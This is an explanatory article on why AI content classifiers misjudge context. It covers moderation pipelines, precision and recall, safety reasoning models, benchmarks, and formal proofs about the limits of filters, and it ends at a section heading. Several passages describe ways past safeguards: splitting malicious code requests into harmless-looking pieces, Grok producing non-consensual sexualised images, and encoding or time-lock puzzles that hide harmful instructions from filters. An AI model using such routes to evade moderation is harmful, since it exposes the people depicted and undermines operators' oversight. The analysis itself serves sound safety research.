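# Why content classifiers for AI text and image generators misjudge context

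## How text and image generators are moderated

Text and image generators are AI systems that produce writing or pictures from a request in ordinary language. Each company that runs one has a policy, meaning its written rules on what its product may generate, and applies it mostly through classifiers. These are models that score how likely a piece of content is to break a rule. There is too much content for people to check by hand. Users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's related products create 4 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

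Classifiers often make mistakes when the right answer depends on something outside the content, such as whether the person in a photograph agreed to its use or why somebody wants a piece of information. There are three competing explanations, each tracing these mistakes to a different part of the moderation system.

### One image request, from prompt to review

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a friend to ChatGPT and asks for a version with the friend in a hospital bed. The image might be a joke for a group chat or the start of a fraudulent appeal for money. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes most of the checks such a request has to pass.

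A prompt filter first checks the user's request before anything is generated. At this stage, OpenAI uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to compare the request with its policy. If the check finds a violation, the product refuses the request and the image generator never starts.

Developers also train the chat model itself to decline some requests. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company now teaches its main reasoning models its safety policies directly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that can turn forbidden requests into harmless ones instead of refusing them. As a result, 6.7% of its images broke policy on a deliberately hostile test, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. This layer has no separate setting for strictness, so a company that wants to change how strict it is usually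 has to retrain the model.

A safety reasoning model, a classifier that reads a written policy and reasons about the case before giving a verdict, examines the uploaded photograph and the text together. The photograph and the phrase "in a hospital bed" are each harmless alone, but combined they make a fabricated scene with a real person in it, and OpenAI tests for fabricated depictions of real people.

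The same model then serves as the output filter, which checks the generated image. Checking the prompt, however carefully, cannot replace this step because the generator adds faces, clothing and surroundings that the user never specified.

The last layer deals with accounts. OpenAI combines automated monitoring with human reviewers and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. In its child-safety work, human experts look at a case only after a classifier has flagged it, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), so this review doesn't catch what the classifiers miss. OpenAI bans users who try to generate or upload child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. When users try to find abusive material through ChatGPT, OpenAI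 now first issues a warning, removes the conversation and imposes a 24-hour pause, and repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

Other companies combine checks in much the same way. McDowell (2026) writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that Runway, which makes creative tools based on generative AI, automatically scans everything users provide, uses classifiers to look for attempts to create abusive content, and manually reviews every flag. Runway sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025.

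Moderating a text request takes fewer steps than moderating an image request, because there is often no picture to inspect and one guard model can check both the prompt and the reply. A guard model is a language model, separate from the one that answers, that is trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe.

### From content to score to action

The safety checker that shipped with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the company Stability AI released to the public in August 2022, is simple enough to show how a score comes about. Its makers did not document the design, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the public code. The finished picture goes through CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and phrases alike into long lists of numbers, in such a way that a picture and a fitting caption end up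 with similar lists. The checker compares the picture's list, *a*, with each of 17 fixed lists, *b*, that stand for forbidden concepts. The comparison is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value approaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold, and the checker blacks out the picture if its score for any concept exceeds that threshold. If the picture comes close to one of three further concepts, all depictions of children, the checker lowers the other thresholds, which makes the filter stricter.

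Judging images by resemblance is imprecise. When Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8, though none were explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, "a man" or "a woman".

Newer classifiers compute their scores differently but produce similar output. OpenAI's free moderation tool returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Inan, Upasani and colleagues explain in *Llama Guard* (2023) that Meta's guard model of the same name writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word, and the probability the model assigns to that word serves as the score.

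A company using a classifier has to choose a score threshold and what happens when content exceeds it. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, mentions blocking the content, sending it to a human reviewer, intervening on the account, and adding friction for people who keep trying. A company can set a different threshold for each of these. The same classifier, with the same scores, can therefore lead to lenient moderation in one product and strict moderation in another. A user whose harmless picture is removed cannot tell whether the score was too high or the threshold too low.

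### Counting the errors

Four numbers describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold. Take 1,000 requests, with invented figures:

| | Violates the policy | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that violates the policy, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the classifier wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. Here the classifier wrongly flags only one acceptable item in twenty, yet more than a third of its flags are mistakes, and that share grows as violations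 become rarer.

Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. A better classifier can improve one without lowering the other. OpenAI estimated that its new CSAM image classifier, released in November 2026, would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, Newsroom America reported. Finding the same number with 52% as many flags would raise precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, which fits the company's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

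Companies that tested the classifier early reported figures that are not directly comparable. fal said that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit said that the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children, which is a measure of recall. Recall can also differ between racial groups, which a single figure does not show. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They want every provider to publish such numbers, partly because organisations need them to decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human review.

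### Known images and new ones

Some automated detection uses hash matching instead of a classifier to find copies of images that someone has already identified. The software computes a perceptual hash, a digital fingerprint that stays recognisable after resizing or compression, and compares it with the fingerprints on a list. NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, both offer such services for known CSAM. The comparison can be a matter of degree. The *CSAM Detection* documentation from Hive, a company that sells moderation software, describes a result that includes the distance between the submitted image and the one on the list.

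Hash matching differs from other methods because people do the judging beforehand. Rodriguez and colleagues note that the fingerprints come from material that somebody has identified and verified. The software only has to establish that a picture is the same as one already verified, without estimating anyone's age.

Hash matching is of little use at first for a generator's own output, because a newly generated image is not yet on any list. It can become a known image later, since NCMEC also keeps a list of AI-generated CSAM. Companies therefore use hash matching and classifiers together. In 2025 OpenAI used hash matching for known material and a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn for material that might be new. A classifier's verdict on a new image is only an estimate, and the providers of free tools treat it as one. Organisations that want free access to OpenAI's new classifier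 must have a way to review and report what it flags, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

### What each generation of filter could take into account

The oldest filters are word lists, which detect whether a term is present but not how it is used. Trained classifiers could assess a whole passage. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes one built at OpenAI that covered categories such as sexual content, hateful content, violence and self-harm. A classifier of this type is not given the policy. It infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples, so changing a rule requires retraining. The Stable Diffusion checker of the same year examined only the finished picture, and all 17 of its concepts were sexual, so it let violence and gore through. Guard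 models, from 2023, also take into account the conversation and the rules. Llama Guard receives a written list of categories along with the exchange and judges the two speakers separately, so a question about how to buy a tiger in America can pass while a reply that recommends stealing one from a zoo does not. With the safety reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, a developer supplies a full policy when the content is judged, can revise it without retraining, and can read the reasoning behind each verdict. In April 2026 OpenAI described its image monitor as trained to reason about content policies, and by September the description also included the intent of the prompt.

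Older moderation tools are still in use. OpenAI advises developers to consider blocking keywords and web addresses related to CSAM. It has also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform one that reasons from the policy. Reasoning is also slow and requires a lot of computing power. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had taken up as much as 16% of all the computing involved in some recent launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out relevant material, and the reasoning model reviews only that material. As a result, the reasoning model cannot catch anything the smaller classifiers miss.

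### Context, and three different boundaries

Context means the facts that affect whether content is acceptable but may not appear in it, such as age, consent, purpose, audience and place. Policies often depend on these facts. OpenAI defines its "sexual" category as content meant to arouse, with an exception for sex education and wellness, so the rule depends partly on purpose. Another category covers sexual content that includes anyone under 18. That category accepts only text, so the tool can't assess a picture on its own for it. In the hospital bed example, the photograph doesn't show whether the friend agreed.

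What is illegal, what a policy forbids and what is wrong are different things, though discussions of moderation often conflate them. CSAM is all three, which may be why the categories can look the same. OpenAI forbids using its services to promote unhealthy dieting to minors or to shame them for their bodies, whether or not a given case is a crime. Its tests for Images 2.5 include religious satire, which American law protects. A policy can also be looser than the law. A picture of a religious figure that a company allows may be illegal in a country with a blasphemy law. The law does not always match what is right, either. In the United States it is illegal to test AI models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, although such tests would be meant to protect children. OpenAI has backed a New York bill that would legally protect this work.

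Recall and precision measure a classifier only against its company's policy. An item counts as a violation if a person or another model, following the company's guidelines, labeled it as one, and OpenAI acknowledges that the automated labels in its own evaluation may contain errors. Inan and colleagues had to write a sample set of categories for Llama Guard because no common standard existed. A classifier could match its labels perfectly and still block lawful speech or allow a picture made to humiliate someone.

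One explanation for why classifiers misjudge context is that they are not yet good enough, and that more capable models with better training will detect clues that current ones miss. Another is that the content doesn't contain the deciding facts, so no classifier can recover them from the content alone. A third is that laws, company policies and thoughtful people differ on where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable content lies, so there is no single right answer for a classifier to match.

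## The case that better classifiers will close the gap

People who expect better classifiers to solve the problem attribute the old ones' mistakes to small models, categories set in advance and too few examples of unusual cases. They argue that a model that can reason about a written policy can apply it to a case nobody has labelled, so mistakes about context should become rarer as models improve.

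Dave Willner, who led content policy at Facebook and later trust and safety at OpenAI, has made this case since at least January 2024. That month, he and Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led Facebook's civic integrity team, set out the idea in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024). In 2010, Willner and about a dozen Facebook colleagues deleted posts by hand using a one-page checklist, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*. The checklist grew into hundreds of pages of standards, which thousands of moderators enforced, and Facebook added classifiers to filter some content. Willner told an audience at Harvard in March 2024 that content moderation "doesn't work very well". He said that moderators typically have too little training and fail to pick up nuance, irony and context, and that automated systems miss the same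 things.

In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (2026), Willner attributes the failures to training classifiers on labelled examples. A classifier learns what hate speech "looks like" in those examples, which may differ from what the policy says. Relabelling the data after a policy change can take months, so he proposes a model that reads the policy itself.

Willner, for example, took about an hour to build a classifier for requests to undress or sexualise real people, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made such images in large numbers. The classifier detects direct, euphemistic and hypothetical requests in several languages, and it does not flag requests for new pictures of fictional characters. He concluded that platforms that still allow this abuse do so by choice. The classifier performed well on real requests from X, but Willner had not tried it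 on a second dataset and expected somewhat lower accuracy there. He also has a commercial interest, since he and Chakrabarti founded Zentropi, which develops such classifiers. The example also suits his argument because a rule against all such edits makes no exception for consent, so the classifier does not need information about whether the person in the photograph agreed.

### How a safety reasoning model reaches a verdict

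Suppose a video game forum wants to find posts about cheating, an example OpenAI gives. A guard model trained on fixed labels might have categories for violence and hate but none for cheating. To add one, the forum has to get people to label thousands of posts and then retrain the model. Retraining adjusts the model until its labels match the human ones, so the model can only learn the rule from what the flagged posts have in common. If most of them name a certain piece of cheating software, the model may also flag a player who asks how to report that software.

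Llama Guard, a guard model, receives a list of categories with every exchange, but *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes its flexibility as limited because a developer can exempt a category but must retrain the model to make structural changes.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety reasoning model for text, works differently. The company released it in October 2025 in two sizes that anyone can download and run. The forum would write its own policy, and the model would handle each post in this order:

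1. It takes in the policy and the post together.
2. It writes out its reasoning, for example that the policy forbids advice on cheating but allows complaints about it, and that this post is a complaint.
3. It gives a verdict.
4. The forum's own software then removes the post, sends it to a person or leaves it up.

After a wrong verdict, the reasoning can help the forum find the sentence in the policy that needs rewriting.

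OpenAI developed this approach with an internal model called Safety Reasoner. During training, the model labelled content under a policy and earned a reward when its judgment matched an expert's. This taught it how to get from a policy to a verdict, including for policies that were not in its training. But the written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to the verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that it can contain made-up material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy.

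A model can also receive a policy and fail to follow it. Willner says that even the most advanced models tend to fall back on the standards of their own safety training. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to prevent this by training a small model on contradictory examples. The examples covered seven subjects, including hate speech and drug sales, with policies that ranged from very permissive to very strict. The same post could therefore break one policy and comply with another. Relying on a general sense of what is offensive would get many of these cases wrong, so the model had to learn to use the text of the policy.

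The same team found a way to detect unclear policies. They had a language model reword each policy, then had a labelling system apply both versions to the same posts. Where the labels differed, the team checked the posts by hand and clarified the policy, repeating this until the two versions gave nearly the same results. Some apparent misjudgments by classifiers therefore come from badly drafted policies, and better drafting can remove them.

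Developers can also adapt policies to new risks. ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026, can generate images full of detailed text. An expert found a few of its infographics accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and had its safety reasoning model apply it to all inputs and outputs. OpenAI reported that recall and precision on 772 test images were comparable to those of its text systems, but did not give the figures.

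### Results so far

In August 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 labelled content about as well as lightly trained people but worse than experienced moderators, according to Just Security. Newer models are given harder tests.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, while the general-purpose models OpenAI built them from scored 32.5% and 32.1%. Training on policies therefore added 11 to 14 points, and the larger size added fewer than 3. This supports Willner's diagnosis more than it supports simply using bigger models. Yet even Safety Reasoner, the best model in the test, scored 52.2%, so it got at least one policy wrong in nearly half the cases.

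Other tests use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with 64% precision and 80% recall has an F1 score of 71%. On ToxicChat, a public set of questions people asked a chatbot, the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard had F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%, slightly below the 81.0% of OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking.

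CoPE, the small model trained on contradictory examples, scored an F1 of 91% for hate speech on its developers' own test, against 74% for Llama Guard 3. On Ethos, a hate speech test from outside the team, the scores were 84% and 83%. Reading the policy may matter less when the policy is close to the usual definition of hate speech.

In May 2026 Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* reported on a successor to CoPE. Its average F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the original, 0.78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 0.75 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and 0.52 for Llama Guard 4. Zentropi again ran the test itself, but the gap between models that follow a supplied policy and guard models with fixed categories is too large to dismiss easily. Scores also varied widely by subject. The best score for self-harm was 0.94, while none of the 18 models exceeded 0.75 for harassment. Chakrabarti and colleagues had seen a similar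 weakness in the first version and couldn't tell whether the data or the subject caused it.

These scores also don't cover some of the hardest questions about context. Chakrabarti and colleagues excluded rules that require inferring an author's intentions or checking whether a claim is true, and used only policies that different people applied in nearly the same way. Willner himself says that a rule such as "this feels creepy" may not work for a machine.

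Tests with images show more clearly how training on a single policy can go wrong. Piao and colleagues took harmful pictures, used an image editor to make harmless near-copies, and had people label all of them under five policies of increasing strictness. When they trained a model by example on the most permissive policy, under which everything was safe, it also called everything safe under the other four. QwenGuard-7B, a guard model, scored 84.6 on the benchmark that matched its training and 32.8 on the new benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model without that training, scored 48.7 on the new benchmark. The researchers' own method, which shows a model the policy and rewards it for correct verdicts, scored 49.4, only 0.7 points above the general model.

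*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that pairs 265 images with 28 policies, so that a nude figure might be acceptable in medical teaching and forbidden on a family site. Three models recorded plain facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A fixed rule then turned those facts into a label. The image and the policy together therefore contained the information needed to decide each case. People who took the test got 89% right. The specialised guard models got between 47% and 53%, about the same as guessing, and the best commercial model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, got 74.2%. The classifiers must account for most of that shortfall, as the engineering view predicts, although some labels may be wrong.

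Training raised a model's overall accuracy from 52.6% to 78.1%. The researchers gave it pairs of cases with the same image but opposite correct verdicts, and rewarded it for scoring the forbidden case higher. On policies unlike those used in training, however, the trained model reached only 69.9%, compared with 78.3% for Gemini and 90% for people.

Other groups report similar gains. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a model for text and images that can answer at once or check the rules one by one. When the rules change, it is 74% accurate, compared with 65% for a general model. *AdaGuard* (2026) applies the idea to the behaviour of AI agents. One of its models judged 89.3% of cases correctly on one benchmark but 71.8% on another, so a single figure is a poor guide to how a classifier will do elsewhere.

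Long policies are much harder for models to apply. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models to name every rule that the conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 separate rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed such rules in invented terms that no model could have seen before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases at the simplest level, 35.3% at the next and 12.9% at the hardest. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%.

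This is a strict standard. A typical conversation broke about six rules, and a filter that only has to block the conversation needs to find just one of them. Still, the errors were about context. GPT-5.5 sometimes took the chatbot to be endorsing a statement it had quoted or denied. Models also applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

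When the researchers organised the relevant rules in advance and asked gpt-oss-safeguard about them one at a time, its score at the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model could apply many of the rules but failed to combine them correctly. A company can solve some of this problem with better software, but that requires many more checks.

Whether reasoning helps depends on the task. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.5 little on the simplest policies but a good deal on the hardest. Song and colleagues found that a general model, Qwen3.5-35B, rose from 60.2% to 67.2% when it reasoned first, though each verdict then took about 13 seconds instead of an eighth of a second. Their own specialised model did worse when trained to reason than when trained to answer directly. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models, so their figures may understate what the best classifiers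 can do now.

### OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0

Those benchmarks test classifiers on their own. In April 2026 OpenAI published a test of a whole moderation system, with a safety reasoning model as the output filter. It wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce forbidden images and ran them in both modes of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the ordinary "instant" mode and the "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws. Thinking mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect enough. A separate grader model decided which images broke the policy, and OpenAI then worked out which of those each filter would have caught.

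| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations caught by the output filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations caught by either filter | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
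| All images that were acceptable or caught | 3,085 (99.1%) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

The filters missed one violation in eight in thinking mode, compared with one in twenty-five without it, probably because the violations were harder to catch. Recall counts only violating images that the generator made. In thinking mode, the model had already turned many forbidden requests into harmless pictures, so those requests are not counted. They were most likely the blatant ones, which the filters would have caught easily. The steep fall in the prompt filter's recall fits this explanation, since the prompts that still led to violations would be the ones that looked innocent. OpenAI reports that there were fewer violating images, but not how hard they were to catch.

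The two effects almost cancelled out. Violating images that escaped both filters made up 0.87% of the total in instant mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. If the filters had kept their 96.1% recall in thinking mode, they would have missed about 18 images instead of 58, and the safe share would have reached 99.7%. Refusing or redirecting more requests at the generator improves the product's safety less if the filters would have caught most of those requests anyway.

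Two filters protect best when they fail on different cases. If the failures were independent, the share missed by both would be the product of the separate miss rates:

- instant mode: (156 / 685) × (87 / 685) = 2.9%
- thinking mode: (242 / 464) × (107 / 464) = 12.0%

The actual shares were 3.9% and 12.5%. In instant mode, both filters missed the same 27 images, compared with about 20 expected if their errors were independent. This suggests that the filters share a few weaknesses, though a difference of seven images is weak evidence. In thinking mode, the difference was about two images. The rise in joint misses therefore came almost entirely from each filter doing worse on its own. OpenAI gives no breakdown by category, so there could still be a subject on which both filters fail together.

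The 99% figure depends on the grader. OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgments, which reduces random mistakes but not those the grader makes every time. If the grader and the output filter both mistake a degrading picture for harmless satire, that picture never counts as a violation and recall comes out too high. OpenAI also wrote the prompts, and nobody adapted them after seeing what the filters blocked, as a determined attacker would. The company cautions that the prompts don't represent ordinary use. The 6,944 images in thinking mode came from the same 3,112 prompts, so they are not 6,944 independent cases.

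The test also has no false positive rate. All the prompts were meant to produce forbidden images, so a filter that blocked every picture would have scored 100% for both recall and safe output. In instant mode, the grader rated 2,427 images acceptable, but OpenAI does not report how many of them the filters would have blocked. A system could therefore score 99% on this test and still regularly refuse medical illustrations, news pictures and satire.

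## The case that the deciding facts are missing from the content

A more capable classifier can make better use of its input, but it can't recover a fact missing from it. In the hospital bed example, the photograph and the request could be identical whether or not the friend had agreed. On this view, classifiers will still make some mistakes about context however good they become. The basic argument takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Researchers have also proved more ambitious results about the limits of filters, which need more careful reading.

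### The lowest possible error

For an image request, a classifier receives the prompt, the uploaded picture and perhaps some earlier messages. It doesn't receive other relevant facts, such as whether the person in the picture consented or how old they are. If the policy also depends on those facts, two requests with identical inputs can have different correct answers.

Let *p* be the share of requests with a particular *x* that violate the policy. The classifier has to treat all of these requests alike. If it allows them, it is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and if it blocks them, it is wrong in the remaining 1 − *p*. The lowest error it can achieve is the smaller of the two:

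lowest error = min(p, 1 − p)

Suppose a service lets users change the outfit in a photo of an adult only if that person has consented. It receives 100 such requests, and nothing in the photos or the wording distinguishes one from another. The person consented in 70 cases but not in the other 30.

| Decision | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
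| Block all 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Block 30 at random (average) | 21 | 21 | 42 |

The best possible classifier would give each of the 100 requests a score of 0.3. That is an accurate estimate of the risk, but all of them would fall on the same side of any threshold the company set. More training or longer reasoning would not change these figures.

Most people would consider one kind of mistake worse than the other. If wrongly allowing an edit does *c* times as much harm as wrongly blocking one, blocking everything is the better choice when 30*c* is greater than 70, or *c* is above about 2.3. A company that considers a non-consensual edit three times as bad as a refused legitimate one should therefore block all 100 requests, even though 70 of them will be wrongly blocked.

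Anthropic recommends similar reasoning to its chatbot, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. By the calculation above, that makes sense if the harm is about a million times worse than an unnecessary refusal. Anthropic accepts Claude doing other tasks even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because those people could do little damage or because the rest would benefit a great deal.

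A company can also rewrite the policy so that the missing fact no longer matters, as with Willner's blanket rule against undressing real people. If the outfit service banned all such edits, its classifier could make no errors on these 100 requests. The 70 users with permission would still lose the feature, but the company would no longer count their cases as mistakes.

The formula applies to one *x* at a time. For most requests, *p* is probably close to 0 or 1, so the lowest possible error is tiny. A weak classifier may also fail to distinguish two requests that a stronger one would tell apart, so some of the information that seems to be missing can turn out to be in the request. The overall minimum error is the average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*) across all traffic, and better classifiers can approach it but not go below it.

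Ordinary benchmarks can't measure that minimum. Annotators who see only the same photo and prompt as the classifier don't know whether the person consented to the edit either, so their labels can't reveal these mistakes. To measure it, researchers would have to sample actual requests and ask the people in the pictures whether they consented.

### Ordinary emails and intimate images

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this argument to the misuse of language models in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). In small tests, they had found that these models can write persuasive phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. But they point out that "phishing emails are just regular emails". An email about an urgent deadline might tell the recipient to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the model never receives. They conclude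 that a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails, including legitimate marketing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a chatbot can't tell whether an essay question is somebody's homework. It can also summarise a news story accurately for a user who then presents the summary misleadingly. They expect chatbots to allow some harmful uses and refuse some innocent requests. They therefore want most defences placed where the harm happens, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

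They make exceptions for content that is unacceptable however it is used, such as AI-generated CSAM. At first they also included non-consensual intimate images. A reader pointed out that the model lacks the information to determine whether the person consented, and they corrected the essay to say that the only way to refuse all such images is to refuse all intimate images. They think this is worthwhile, unlike a ban on emails. The model lacks much the same information in both cases, but users would lose far more from a ban on emails.

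Their claim about emails is stronger than the arithmetic supports. Some requests for phishing emails contain clues, such as an instruction to imitate a particular bank, and a classifier can act on those while letting other emails through. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that intervening at the model level sometimes makes sense and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The arithmetic is consistent with both positions, because it limits a classifier only on requests that look alike.

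Capable attackers seem to send requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking group whose openly malicious requests ChatGPT refused. The group then asked for pieces of code that were not harmful in themselves and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI writes that a "meaningful share" of the threats it finds involve such ambiguous requests, for example to translate a text or build a website. It doesn't give the share and can only describe the operations it detected.

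Missing facts don't explain every failure over consent, though. In January 2026 nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other to Grok and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They told Grok, falsely, that the people in the photos had not consented. It still produced the images in 45 of 55 cases in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In 17 of those first 45 cases, the reporters had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests. The deciding fact, as far as any system could know it, was in the prompt. Either xAI's safeguards failed to act on it or the company had not designed them to.

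### Two sets of proofs about filters

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filters that judge a text by its meaning, instead of checking it for particular words, have more general limits. They start with programs, since language models often write code. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Only some programs behave harmfully, so no filter can correctly sort every program into harmful and harmless.

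Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that is right about nearly every program people actually write. Still, Glukhov and colleagues note that malicious software is difficult to detect in practice, especially when its makers try to hide what it does.

Their second result applies to texts of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

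- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, such as encryption, if the user asks for it.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter doesn't know which one the user has in mind.
- A disguised version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it.

Suppose a filter permits a poem and forbids a set of instructions. Some reversible transformation turns those instructions into that poem. The poem might therefore be the instructions in disguise, and under the third assumption the filter has to forbid it. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

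This is the missing-fact argument again, with the user's private code as *z*. But the conclusion depends on a very strict standard, which forbids any text that could be forbidden content in disguise. No company moderates that strictly, and one that tolerates a small risk can permit the poem, because hardly anyone who receives a poem will decode it into something else. The proof also covers only filters that check the output alone. A system that also checks the user's instructions might notice the request for a transformation. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result would not apply to such a system, although they expect it to have other weaknesses.

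Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, examine prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Companies have good reason to build them that way, since a filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run, and somebody would have to make sure that the filter was safe too. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of work to open. One kind uses this calculation:

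f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Here *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Everyone else has to square *r*, keep the remainder and repeat this *t* times, and adding more computers doesn't speed it up. If such a puzzle hides a harmful instruction, a model with time for *t* steps can recover it, but a filter with much less time can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

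Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some way of producing harmful prompts that defeats every filter of this kind. They assume that secure time-lock puzzles exist. They also designed the model to find and open hidden puzzles, and they accept that its behaviour may seem contrived. The proof doesn't show that ChatGPT or any other existing product behaves like this.

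Strictly speaking, the deciding fact in this case is in the prompt, and a filter with enough computing time could extract it, so the result partly supports people who want more powerful classifiers. Ball and colleagues also have versions that defeat much stronger filters, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a key of its own.

Ball and colleagues' result for output filters is closer to the missing-fact argument. For any model, they construct a second model and a standard of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. The result matters only where harm is difficult to judge from the output, as in their example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers.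 It doesn't matter for outputs that a filter can easily recognise as harmful, such as a graphic picture.

They argue that artificial examples still deserve attention because some have predicted real attacks. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum through a type of flaw that had once seemed theoretical. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), which draws on this research, concludes more modestly that some harmful output can remain when filters have limited computing power, but that existing systems are not inevitably unsafe.

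None of these proofs gives an error rate. A worst-case result shows that at least one input will defeat the filter, but people might never send that input, or every attacker might soon learn to use it. To estimate how often a filter fails in ordinary use, a company needs to know what people ask for.

### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

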